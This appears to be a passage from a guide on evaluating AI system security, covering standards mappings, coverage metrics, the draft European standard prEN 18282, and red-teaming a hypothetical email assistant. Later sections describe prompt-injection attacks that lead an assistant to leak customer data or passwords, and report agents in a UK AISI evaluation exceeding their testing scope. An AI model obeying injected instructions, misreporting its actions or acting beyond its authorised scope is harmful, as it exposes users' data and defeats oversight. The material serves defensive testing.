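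OWASP also has the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard, a checklist of technical requirements for AI applications with three levels of verification. Where a clause in another standard is too vague, evaluators could borrow wording from this checklist instead of writing a criterion from scratch.

Some attacks require several controls, and the company may be able to replace one with another. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) therefore assigns mandatory and compensating controls to the mitigations in ATLAS. The company needs all of the mandatory controls but can choose among the compensating ones. For the stolen customer list, an evaluator could make limited database rights mandatory and accept either a block on outside mail or a confirmation by the employee. ATLAS links techniques to mitigations but describes the mitigations in general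 terms, so someone still has to decide which controls and evidence satisfy them.

### Two measures of coverage

Once the table of links is complete, the evaluator can count its gaps. Coverage is the share of the attacks in a threat model that a set of requirements or tests addresses, which gives two figures:

Requirement coverage = relevant techniques with at least one matching requirement ÷ all relevant techniques

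Test coverage = relevant techniques with at least one test ÷ all relevant techniques

In an invented example, nine of 12 relevant techniques have a matching requirement and five have a test. Requirement coverage is 9/12, or 75 per cent, and test coverage is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. If a supplier advertises only "75 per cent coverage", customers won't learn that seven of the 12 techniques have no test.

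The percentages also hide how far the requirements and tests overlap. At least two techniques must have both, because 9 + 5 is two more than 12, and at most five can. The evaluator should therefore publish the full count, which might look like this:

| | Test | No test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| No requirement | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Five techniques have a requirement but no test. The evaluator should write tests for them, starting with those that rank highest in the threat model and using ATLAS's maturity labels to break ties. One technique has a test but no requirement, so the assistant could fail the test without breaching a requirement. A customer could fix this by adding one to the contract. Two techniques have neither, and probably nobody would notice them without the table.

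Both percentages depend on which techniques the analyst put on the list. In 2025 Kiribuchi and colleagues described five attacks that ATLAS didn't contain, including adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model further to weaken its safeguards, and Rowhammer, which corrupts data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. An analyst who compiled the list from ATLAS alone would have left these attacks out, which could have made both percentages look better.

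Neither figure measures how thorough a test was. One malicious invoice in English raises test coverage as much as 50 invoices in five languages do.

### Requirements that answer no listed attack

The evaluator can also use the table to find clauses that aren't linked to any attack. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense found many such clauses when it mapped SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, to ATT&CK. Its *NIST 800-53 MAPPING SCOPE* excludes nine of the catalogue's 20 control families, including training, audit, incident response, planning and personnel security. The Center left out audit controls because they "detect successful attacks" instead of preventing them.

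A company still needs many of these controls. All three criteria for the assistant use logs as evidence, so an evaluator could hardly judge whether it meets them without audit controls. Incident response limits the harm after an attack succeeds.

*An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK®'s Mitigations* (Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan, 2025) compares ATT&CK with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products that connect to a network. It finds no matching mitigation for the Act's requirements on data minimisation, data erasure and vulnerability coordination. Erasing old customer records limits what an attacker can steal, even though it doesn't stop a malicious email.

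A clause with no link to an attack may also point to a gap in the threat model. If a standard requires a lock on the server room and the threat model includes no attacker who could walk in, the analyst should ask why. Other clauses don't apply. For instance, the company can ignore ETSI's requirement to publish hashes of model components if it gives no components to anyone else.

Whether a clause is linked to an attack depends partly on who makes the table. The Center excluded awareness training because it doesn't address specific threats. ATT&CK, however, lists user training as a mitigation. It is one of three mitigations for company networks that Ruohonen and colleagues couldn't match to the Act.

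### How MITRE's Center linked controls to ATT&CK

The Center's mapping of SP 800-53 contained more than 6,300 links when it first appeared, according to MITRE. The Center worked on it with the security company AttackIQ, the Center for Internet Security and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

The analysts used the mitigations in ATT&CK to link controls to techniques. They started from a mitigation, such as protecting stored passwords, and reviewed the techniques it counters. They then looked for controls that would achieve the same thing, and recorded the links. They left out techniques that attackers use before they get into a system, such as reconnaissance, so a missing link there doesn't show that SP 800-53 has no useful control.

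Many controls are linked to a large number of attack techniques. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists 1,075 links for 18 access controls, an average of about 60 each, and 946 for eight configuration controls, an average of about 118. A control linked to that many techniques is unlikely to work equally well against all of them.

*Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (Bergeron and Bah, 2026) describes a later mapping with far fewer links per control. It connects more than 200 of the Cloud Security Alliance's controls to ATT&CK through about 900 links, an average of four or five each. The two sets of controls differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the analysts also differed in what they counted as a link.

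For the cloud mapping, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense worked with the Cloud Security Alliance, the banks Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Fortinet. It published a rationale for the links, so readers can follow the reasoning. But the method that Bergeron and Bah describe has no step in which two analysts map the same controls separately and compare results. Instead, the Center asks users to review the links, and it has revised some SP 800-53 links after such feedback. This removes errors that users notice but gives no estimate of how many remain.

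The Infosec Institute's *How to map MITRE ATT&CK against security controls* quotes Jon Baker, then the Center's director of research and development, as calling such mappings "often error prone and difficult to maintain". They are hard to maintain because the catalogues keep changing. The cloud mapping of January 2026 uses version 17.1 of ATT&CK, and by October MITRE had released version 20.

For the security features of some cloud platforms, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense also scores each link as minimal, partial or significant. Its *Methodology Overview* explains that the score reflects how well a control counters the attacker's behaviour, how often it operates and how accurate it is. However, the analysts learn about the controls from the available documentation, so even a "significant" score is a judgement based on a description, not a test result.

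All of these mappings are to ATT&CK. For the company assistant, they help in writing criteria for the stolen administrator's password but help little with the malicious email. The OWASP AI Exchange listed mapping its own material to NIST, ATLAS and ETSI as one of its priorities for the first half of 2026.

### Links made by software

Because mapping by hand is slow, researchers have tried to automate it. *Enhancing RMF and ATT&CK Mapping Accuracy through Sentence-BERT and Mitigation Parameters Integration* (2026) proposes a program that compares the wording of 1,189 controls with that of ATT&CK's 44 mitigations, then follows ATT&CK's links from the mitigations to the techniques. Going through the mitigations should help, because they describe defences, as controls do, while techniques describe attacks in different words.

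The program picks five techniques for each control. The best version found 74 per cent of the Center's links, counting only the controls for which the program suggested something. If the Center had made 100 links and only 50 of them involved those controls, a program that found 37 of the 50 would score 74 per cent on this measure but 37 per cent overall.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the Center's counts. If a control has 60 links, five suggestions can include at most a twelfth of them, so the test presumably used a much smaller set of links.

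A program that reproduced the Center's links perfectly would reproduce their errors too. *SMSI* (2026), which automates threat modelling for systems that combine software with physical equipment, also treats the Center's links as ground truth, despite Baker's warning. It is more cautious about automation, citing earlier work in which matching by similar wording could help people choose controls but not replace them.

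### A mapping with recorded disagreements

Ruohonen and colleagues linked ATT&CK's mitigations to 12 groups of requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act. The first author made the links, the other two reviewed them and raised objections, and all three settled the objections by negotiation. They recorded only four disagreements and described their agreement as very good.

That is more than most mappings offer, but it probably overstates how well three people would agree if they worked independently, because the reviewers could see the first author's links. People can easily accept a plausible link that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

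The researchers also let each mitigation link only to its most representative requirement. The reviewers raised five more objections about relationships within the Act and within ATT&CK, and the researchers concluded that their rules were too restrictive. An evaluator should allow several links per mitigation. For example, limiting the assistant's database rights helps against both the malicious email and the curious employee.

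### OpenCRE and MOSAIC

A company that follows ten standards would need 45 tables to link each one to every other (10 × 9 ÷ 2). OpenCRE, an open-source project that Spyros Gasteratos, Rob van der Veer and others started, avoids this by linking the sections of each standard to shared topics. Ten sets of links are enough, because sections that share a topic are connected through it. A user who looks up session time-outs, for example, can find criteria from several standards, along with testing guides and descriptions of threats.

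OpenCRE invites authors to choose the topics for their own documents by adding its links to the text, which its software then scans. The scan keeps the collection up to date, but it can't check whether an author chose the right topic or whether a second author would have chosen the same one.

Connections through a shared topic are also looser than direct links. For example, another standard might require operators to analyse their logs daily, while ETSI's standard only recommends analysis. If both were connected through the topic of logging, a company could wrongly conclude that meeting ETSI's requirement also met the other one.

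Links can also mislead when two documents use the same term differently. The European draft and Kiribuchi and colleagues use "model extraction" in different senses, so matching on the term could link a clause about access to the weights file to a test that queries the model.

MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) could reduce such differences. Representatives of several AI security initiatives formed the group on 21 April 2026, according to a press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026). The founding participants include OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The press release does not list MITRE or ETSI among them.

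The group's first tasks are to set up a platform for sharing plans, agree on rules for working together, and define basic terms such as safety, security and risk. The OWASP AI Exchange has contributed a taxonomy, built on OpenCRE, that links terms and controls across the participants' standards. The taxonomy was still in beta in April, and the announcement doesn't mention any check of its links. Evaluators would probably gain more from common names for attacks than from common definitions of basic terms.

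### Matching by keyword

Searching two documents for the same word is quicker than any of these methods but much less reliable. Carroll's *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository*, a 2025 paper from a European conference on cyber warfare, combines ATLAS with the repository, a database of AI risks drawn from existing frameworks. Carroll demonstrates the approach by searching for "poisoning", which returns three risks in the repository and five techniques in the online viewer for ATLAS.

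Only one of the five techniques, Poison Training Data, concerns the data a model learns from. The others are conventional attacks, such as ARP cache poisoning, which redirects traffic on a local network, and SEO poisoning, which pushes malicious pages up the search results. Carroll also presents Poison ML Model and two similar entries as mitigations, although they are attack techniques.

Carroll, the paper's only author, reports no check by a second person. Carroll recommends the search as easy enough for engineers without a security background, but those engineers are the least likely to notice that ARP cache poisoning doesn't belong in the results.

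### Checking a mapping, and its limits

An evaluator can check a mapping with little effort by having two people fill in the same table separately. Suppose the table has 12 techniques and 10 clauses, or 120 cells. Each person marks 20 links, and 12 of these match. The two agree on 104 cells, or 87 per cent of the table, but 92 of those are cells that both left empty. Of the 28 links that at least one person marked, both marked only 12, or 43 per cent.

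Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

kappa = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

Each person marked a sixth of the cells, so they would agree by chance on (1/6)² + (5/6)² of them, or about 0.72. With *p* at 0.87, kappa is about 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people should discuss the 16 links that only one of them marked before calculating coverage, because those links could change the result.

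Even an undisputed link between a control and an attack shows only that the control is relevant, not that it works. An email filter is relevant to malicious emails whether it stops nearly all of them or none. In the invented example, requirement coverage would still be 75 per cent if every control failed. Published research offers little help here, since Ruohonen and colleagues found hardly any empirical studies of how useful ATT&CK's mitigations are in practice.

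The evaluator can measure what a control contributes by running the same test with it on and off. If 100 of 500 malicious emails succeed without the filter and 95 succeed with it, the filter does very little, however well it matches the clause. If none succeed either way, something else is stopping the attack, perhaps the limits on the assistant's database rights. The evaluator then has to lift those limits on a test copy to measure the filter's effect.

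## The draft European standard prEN 18282, from threats to tests

The draft standard prEN 18282 groups both its measures and its tests by kind of attack, using the list of attacks in the EU's AI Act.

### Article 15(5) and the systems it covers

The Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The company assistant is probably not high-risk while it only answers questions about mail and customers. If the personnel department also started using it to rank job applicants, the company would probably have to meet the requirements, because employment is one of the fields in Annex III.

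Article 15(5), quoted in full in a guideline from Spain's supervisory agency for AI (AESIA, 2025), requires a high-risk system to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

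An evaluator can't tell from Article 15(5) whether the assistant needs a filter for hidden text in job applications, or how well such a filter has to work.

A harmonised standard is meant to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC write it at the Commission's request, and the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If a provider follows the cited standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Providers may choose another route, but they must then make their own case that they meet the law.

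Under the Act, the provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. The company with the assistant is probably both provider and deployer.

The high-risk duties were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them. It entered into force six days before that date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which would include the applicant ranking, and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The Act also has a grace period for older systems, so an evaluator needs to know when the system first went on sale or into service.

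### From circumstances to risks

The document seller iTeh Standards offers a free preview of *prEN 18282* that contains the draft's table of contents, introduction and scope, but stops within the definitions, before the first requirement. The headings show which subjects the draft covers and in what order, but not how strict or vague each provision is, or whether it is a requirement or a recommendation. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but readers can't check this from the preview. Applying the clauses to the assistant therefore takes some guesswork.

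Clause 6 covers the system's circumstances and assets. The draft defines circumstances as specific, short-term conditions and the environment as the lasting structure around the system. The mail server would be part of the assistant's environment, and a week in which 3,000 people apply for one job would be a circumstance. The distinction is useful because recruiters who fall behind in such a week are less likely to check the assistant's ranking. Annex D lists AI-specific assets and is normative, so it is part of the requirements.

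Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities. The draft uses "model flaw" for a weakness in the model itself, such as the assistant's model obeying commands written in a job application. An operational vulnerability is a weakness in how somebody configured or uses the system, such as letting the assistant open every applicant's file when it needs only those for one job.

Clause 8 covers threats. The definitions include two attacks that evaluators can easily overlook. In a model deserialization attack, the attacker hides code in a model file, and the code runs when the software loads or executes the model. This could infect the company's servers before the assistant ranks any applicants. In model input theft, the attacker obtains what people send to the model, here the applications and the recruiters' questions. It is less clear whether the clause covers a dishonest recruiter, since the draft defines cybersecurity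 as resilience against "malicious third parties".

The clause on vulnerabilities has a subclause linking them to threats and measures, and the clause on threats has one linking them to vulnerabilities and measures. If the text matches the headings, the provider has to do this mapping, and the evaluator only has to check it.

Clause 9 covers the relevant risks, including which ones the provider accepts. The draft defines risk in two ways, which can lead to different rankings. Its definition of cybersecurity risk concerns loss or disruption, and a note links it to harm to an organisation. Its general definition, taken from the Act, concerns the probability and severity of harm, and the draft's introduction names harm to safety, health and fundamental rights. Theft of the fine-tuned weights, for example, hurts the company but hardly any applicant, while poisoning the training data so that the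 assistant marks down people from one town hurts those applicants but may cost the company little. The draft has no risk management system of its own and leaves the provider to consider its results in the overall risk management process for the AI system, where a ranking based only on the company's losses would be of limited use.

### The grid of measures

Clause 10, the core of the draft, has a subclause for each of the five problems in Article 15(5). Each subclause has a part for each of the five verbs, which gives a grid of 25 cells. The draft defines "detect" as identifying an actual or attempted attack, and "control" narrowly, as limiting the consequences. The preview ends before the definitions of "prevent", "respond" and "resolve". In the ordinary sense, responding means stopping an attack that is under way, and resolving means removing its cause. The table fills the grid with invented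 measures for the assistant.

| | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Keep outside mail out of the training data | Look for batches of near-identical emails | Stop the fine-tuning run | Remove the doctored emails and train again | Keep an earlier, clean model ready |
| Model poisoning | Install components only from known suppliers | Test new components for hidden triggers | Take the component out of service | Replace it with a clean copy | Run components without network access |
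| Evasion | Train on reworded applications | Flag applications whose rank changes when reworded | Send them to a recruiter | Train on the wording that worked | Let nobody be rejected without a human check |
| Confidentiality attacks | Show ranks but not exact scores | Look for thousands of similar queries | Block the account | Remove sensitive records and train again | Limit queries per account |
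| Model flaws | Test the model before choosing it | Monitor answers for known failures | Switch off the affected function | Train the model further or replace it | Keep the assistant's permissions narrow |

The grid makes an unbalanced defence easy to see. A company that has spent its whole budget on an email filter can fill a few cells under Prevent and Detect but none under Resolve. Many companies would probably find the Resolve column the hardest to fill, because filling it often requires retraining the model, and a company that licenses its model may have no right or means to do so.

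A defence can be weak even when every cell in the grid is filled. An empty cell isn't necessarily a breach of the Act, which requires these measures only where appropriate. The evaluator should ask for the reason behind each empty cell, then test the measures listed in a few of the filled ones.

The row for model flaws doesn't quite fit with the other four, because a flaw is a weakness and the others are attacks. If an applicant exploits the assistant's tendency to obey commands, the provider could enter the case under model flaws or evasion. Entering it in both rows would make the testing look more extensive than it was.

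### The tests and the records

Clause 11 covers verification and testing. Its subclauses roughly follow the rows of the grid, with both kinds of poisoning apparently sharing one.

| Test in clause 11 | What an evaluator could do with the assistant |
|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance testing | Add doctored emails to a copy of the training data, fine-tune a model on it, and see whether the rankings change |
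| Adversarial testing | Reword a weak application in 100 ways and count how often it reaches the shortlist |
| Confidentiality testing | Try to obtain the system prompt and details of earlier applicants |
| Model or algorithm exploitation testing | Check whether applicants can exploit a known weakness, such as a preference for long applications |
| Composite and red-team testing | Combine several attacks, as a determined attacker would |

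The subclause on adversarial testing is the most detailed. The provider identifies the relevant attacks, designs and runs the tests, and makes assumptions about what the attacker knows. For example, an applicant who knows only that software reads the applications will try a few tricks, while one who has seen the system prompt can tailor the application to its criteria. The attacker's knowledge also matters in confidentiality testing, such as in tests for membership inference, but the table of contents lists no item on it in that subclause.

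Composite testing can find attacks that separate tests miss. Suppose an applicant borrows a friend's employee account, collects thousands of the assistant's rankings and trains an imitation on them. The applicant tests different wordings on the imitation until one ranks near the top, then submits an application with that wording. A tester looking only at confidentiality might consider the copied ranking function a minor loss, and one trying to fool the assistant without a copy might run out of time before finding a wording that works.

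Another subclause covers life-cycle triggers, the events after which a system must be tested. For the assistant, these could include a new round of fine-tuning, a new model from the outside developer or access to another database. ETSI's standard only recommends retesting after a major update, so the draft could be an advance if it makes retesting compulsory.

The subclause on acceptance criteria should define when a test result is good enough. It can't be long, because it shares a page with the headings for exploitation testing, red-team testing and the start of clause 12. That leaves too little room to list thresholds for every attack and type of system, so providers will probably have to set most of them themselves.

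Clause 12 covers documentation in the same sequence, with records of circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, and measures with their tests. An evaluator can pick one threat, such as hidden text in applications, and look for its risk rating, its measure and a dated test result. The clause also covers the instructions for use, which matter most when one company supplies a system and another uses it. If the supplier tested the assistant only with outgoing mail switched off, it should state this in the instructions, because a customer who switches outgoing mail on is using an untested configuration.

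### Conventional security stays outside

The German standards body's project page, DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026), confirms that the draft doesn't address conventional cybersecurity. According to the draft's introduction, other standards and established practices typically cover servers, networks and ordinary software. The drafters therefore don't have to repeat long lists of requirements. Such standards continue to appear. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced one in November 2026 for the EU's law on connected products.

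However, the general duty in Article 15(5) covers all system vulnerabilities, so a company could follow the draft in full and still fail to comply with the law. BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the project proposal, quotes an early request from the Commission that explicitly included attacks on "the underlying ICT infrastructure".

The draft has no normative reference making another security standard compulsory, which could have closed the gap. Conventional requirements still apply where a law or contract imposes them, but a claim of conformity with prEN 18282 does not cover the whole system. An evaluator should ask which other standard covers the hosting software and who checked the software against it.

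### Alternative measures

Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation. The standard allows this because, according to its introduction, AI security techniques are still developing and are not equally mature or available for every type of system. For example, the company can't train its licensed model to ignore commands in applications if only the outside developer can change the weights. A rigid requirement would prevent the assistant from conforming even if the company had a better solution, such as removing the assistant's access to everything except the application it is ranking.

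The objection is that the provider writes its own justification. The visible part of the draft doesn't define "reasonably attainable", which could mean technically possible or affordable. One company might narrow the assistant's permissions, while another might send its recruiters a memo about suspicious applications and call that its alternative.

The evaluator can settle many such cases by running the test the original technique would have had to pass. If 200 applications with hidden commands change no rankings, the alternative works, at least against those commands. If the memo is the only safeguard and 60 of the applications reach the shortlist, a well-written justification shouldn't count for much.

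### One subclause for generative AI

Clause 10 covers threats to generative AI in a single subclause at the end. This subclause can't be much longer than a page, out of about twelve for the whole clause, and the table of contents doesn't divide it into the five kinds of measure. The preview gives no reason, but the most likely one is that the drafters followed Article 15(5), whose list doesn't mention generative AI. Much of the grid applies to language models anyway, since attackers can poison their training data or steal their weights.

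But prompt injection fits the grid poorly. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", such as faint noise in a picture. A paragraph of hidden commands in a job application isn't a small change. It could still count as model evasion, which the draft defines more broadly as any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. Two evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the measures and tests for evasion apply to hidden commands.

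The drafters defined both direct and indirect prompt injection, which none of ETSI's provisions mentions by name. A short subclause may be enough if it requires the right tests. The brevity hardly matters for a system that scores loan applications from a table of numbers. An evaluator of the assistant should write separate criteria for prompt injection and not rely on the row for evasion.

### After the enquiry

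On 7 May 2026, CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. That was more than eight months after the due date iTeh Standards lists. The public in Germany could comment until 15 July, according to DIN (2026). We found no result of the vote, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, whose list includes standards published in 2026, still shows the draft as under development.

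If the enquiry on an AI standard is positive, CEN and CENELEC can speed up the process by skipping the Formal Vote that normally follows and leaving the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They describe this as an exceptional, temporary measure to meet urgent demand. A mistake pointed out in July 2026 could therefore remain in the first edition. However, prEN 18282 may not take this route, since the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* (2026) still lists a formal vote among the stages to come.

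According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the acceleration, which also included a smaller drafting group for the most delayed drafts, could undermine consensus. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) raised a related concern in November about how open the process is.

The planned publication date for prEN 18282 is 12 January 2027. CEN and CENELEC adopted another standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and it applied as a harmonised standard from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the Commission took the same three months over prEN 18282, companies could rely on it from about mid-April 2027, more than seven months before the duties for Annex III systems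 begin. However, this estimate is based on only one example, and the prEN 18282 project has already missed one date.

EN 18286 was the first standard for the Act to appear in the Official Journal, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, so it doesn't help a company show that its system resists attack. Until CEN and CENELEC publish the cybersecurity standard, a supplier who claims to comply with "EN 18282" is citing a standard that doesn't exist. The draft's cover prohibits calling the document a European Standard.

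### Spain's guideline in the meantime

Until harmonised standards are available, companies can use the free Spanish guideline, which AESIA revised in December 2025 for this purpose. It isn't legally binding, and it predates the amendment that moved the deadlines.

Under the guideline, providers should list the system's assets and the people who interact with them, identify each asset's vulnerabilities, choose controls and review them regularly. It also recommends recording who is responsible for each combination of person, asset and vulnerability. Its list of threats is wider than the one in Article 15(5) and includes denial of service and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns about a model from physical signs such as power consumption or response times. The guideline also counts insiders who act outside their role as unauthorised third parties, so it would cover the dishonest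 recruiter. In the English version, "investment attacks" means inversion attacks, evidently because the Spanish word *inversión* has both meanings.

One worked example covers a workplace attendance system, which is close to the assistant's new job. The provider scans for vulnerabilities with every release and whenever it adds training data. It reviews security every quarter and has an outside audit every year. An evaluator could adopt this schedule almost unchanged.

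Other suggestions would produce evidence but little security. AESIA mentions a confirmation window in which users declare that they have read the security instructions. An evaluator can quickly check that the window appears, but a recruiter who routinely clicks it away is no better at spotting a manipulated application.

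## Red teaming, or how the attacks are tried out

The threat model identifies the attackers and their goals, and the criteria define failure. In the red-team exercise, people or programs then produce the attacks, and the results depend heavily on who or what produces them.

### Planning the exercise

The company and the testers first agree on the scope in writing. For the company assistant, they could allow attacks on a test copy with its own mail server and a database of invented customers. They would rule out real suppliers, employees' private accounts and the outside developer's servers, because the company doesn't own them and can't authorize attacks on them. They should also name a person who can stop the exercise, and decide what the testers do if they find real customer data. Chang and colleagues suggest setting the scope by asking which operations and data matter most, how much risk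 the company accepts, which threats are common in its industry, which rules apply to it and where its AI system is exposed.

Written rules may not be enough when AI agents carry out the attacks. OpenAI describes an evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began on 25 July 2026. The instructions listed several systems as out of scope, but the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of testing. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another laboratory's models. The evaluation measured how well models attack, but anyone who uses agents to test the company assistant faces the same problem, and a firewall that blocks every out-of-scope address is a better safeguard than an instruction to stay in scope.

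Testers take their assumptions about the attacker from the threat model, and researchers often assume a well-informed attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much, so the researchers call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single-turn attack. That claim is a little too confident, since participants with more time might have found more successful attacks.

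Generous assumptions about what an attacker knows are still sensible, because the testers may have two weeks and a criminal may have a year. If time permits, the testers can play both a stranger who guesses that an assistant reads the mail and someone who has read the system prompt. If only the second gets the customer list, the company learns that its protection depends on keeping the prompt secret.

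The testers then choose techniques, starting with the ATLAS entries linked to the highest-ranked threats. They list each technique they skip, with the reason. The attacks should also fit the system's work, so a doctored invoice is a better test of the company assistant than a request for a rude poem. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, whose test results can mislead if the prompts have nothing to do with banking.

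### Running and recording the attempts

Testers usually begin with known attacks, which quickly show whether the system has any obvious weakness. If an attack in an invoice fails, they look at what the assistant did with the invoice, change it and send it again. After each attempt they restore the test copy, because a leftover email or an overwritten record could affect the next one. They also keep the model version and settings fixed. They give the assistant some ordinary work as well, because an assistant that refused to read any invoice would resist every attack but be useless.

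The assistant's reply is poor evidence of whether an attack succeeded. The assistant can claim to have sent the customer list when no message left the company, or tell the employee that the invoice is in order after sending the list to a stranger. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming services, warns about both errors. The testers should therefore judge success by the log of outgoing mail and the state of the database.

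Dziemian's competition used two checks. A program looked for the harmful action among the agent's tool calls, and a language model scored the agent's final reply, including whether the reply hid the attack from the user. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass both. This test is stricter than most. It is also realistic, because an employee who notices something odd can still call the security team.

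The testers must also record every failed attempt, or nobody can interpret the number of successes. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successful attacks, which is 3.2 per cent of all 271,588 attempts but 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 that participants thought good enough to submit for judging. A supplier could quote either percentage as the "attack success rate".

Finally, the testers link each successful attack to the criterion it breaches. If one invoice makes the assistant email the fake customer list, the assistant fails the criterion that allowed no leaks in 500 attempts. The report should identify the invoice, the ATLAS techniques, the clause of the standard and the log entry.

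However, an adaptive search differs from 500 attempts with a fixed set of invoices. Suppose a tester tries 80 versions of an invoice and only the last one works. The 79 failures show how hard that version was to find, but not how reliable it is. The tester should send it again to several fresh copies and report both results. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, many failed, even against the same model.

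Some findings don't breach any criterion, such as when a tester gets the assistant to accept a stranger's calendar invitation. The evaluator can report these separately and write a criterion for the next round. After the company has fixed the problems, the testers repeat the successful attacks and try to adapt them to the fixes. They should withhold a few attacks from the developer, who might otherwise train the model on all of them.

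### From the model into the network

A hijacked agent can be the start of a conventional attack. The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published hijacking tests in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes one in which the agent could run commands on a simulated computer and was given planted instructions to download and run an unknown program. An agent that follows such instructions lets the attacker run any code on the user's computer. The attacker can then use the techniques in ATT&CK without needing the model.

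The company assistant can't run programs, but it can read email, and people email one another passwords. A stranger could exploit this in four steps.

| Step | Catalogue | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An email instructs the assistant to look for passwords in the employee's mailbox | ATLAS | The model ignores the instruction |
| The assistant finds an administrator's password and sends it to the stranger | ATLAS | The software blocks mail to outside addresses |
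| The stranger logs in to the company's network | ATT&CK | The login also requires a code from the administrator's phone |
| The stranger moves to the backup server and copies the whole customer database | ATT&CK | The company keeps its backups on a separate network |

A joint exercise covering both the model and the network can show that a single email is enough to lose the entire database. Testers who look only at the model would report one leaked password, while those who look only at the network would have to assume that an attacker already had it, which the company might dismiss as far-fetched. The joint exercise also reveals more places to stop the attack, such as the code from the phone, which protects the backups however badly the model behaves.

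Few testers are equally good at getting a password out of an AI assistant and at using it to go further. A company can save time by having one team work on the first part while another starts with a test password and sees how far it gets. At least one attempt should still run from beginning to end, because a mail filter might remove passwords from outgoing messages, and neither team would notice that by testing only its own part.

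### Fixed attacks and newly written ones

The cheapest way to test a model is to run a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks and attacks that anybody can repeat. Every model gets the same test, so benchmarks are useful for comparing products or checking a new version. CAISI's main experiment clearly showed the weakness of this method.

CAISI used AgentDojo, a free framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the chat program Slack. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task encounters data containing instructions for a malicious one. The target was an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI developed new attacks using a random selection of the office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had held back. The benchmark's strongest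 attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, while the strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

Testing the attacks on held-back tasks showed that their wording worked on more than a few examples. The attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they hadn't been written for. Although the model is long out of date, the lesson about benchmarks still applies, because a company that had seen only the 11 per cent would have badly overestimated the model's safety.

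CAISI also found that an average can hide the most important result. Attacks succeeded an average of 57 per cent of the time across five malicious tasks, and 80 per cent when the testers tried each attack 25 times. But success rates differed widely between the tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom. A report on the company assistant should likewise give separate figures for the customer list and for a harmless message.

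Defences, like models, can look stronger than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors. The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different tests and chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence.

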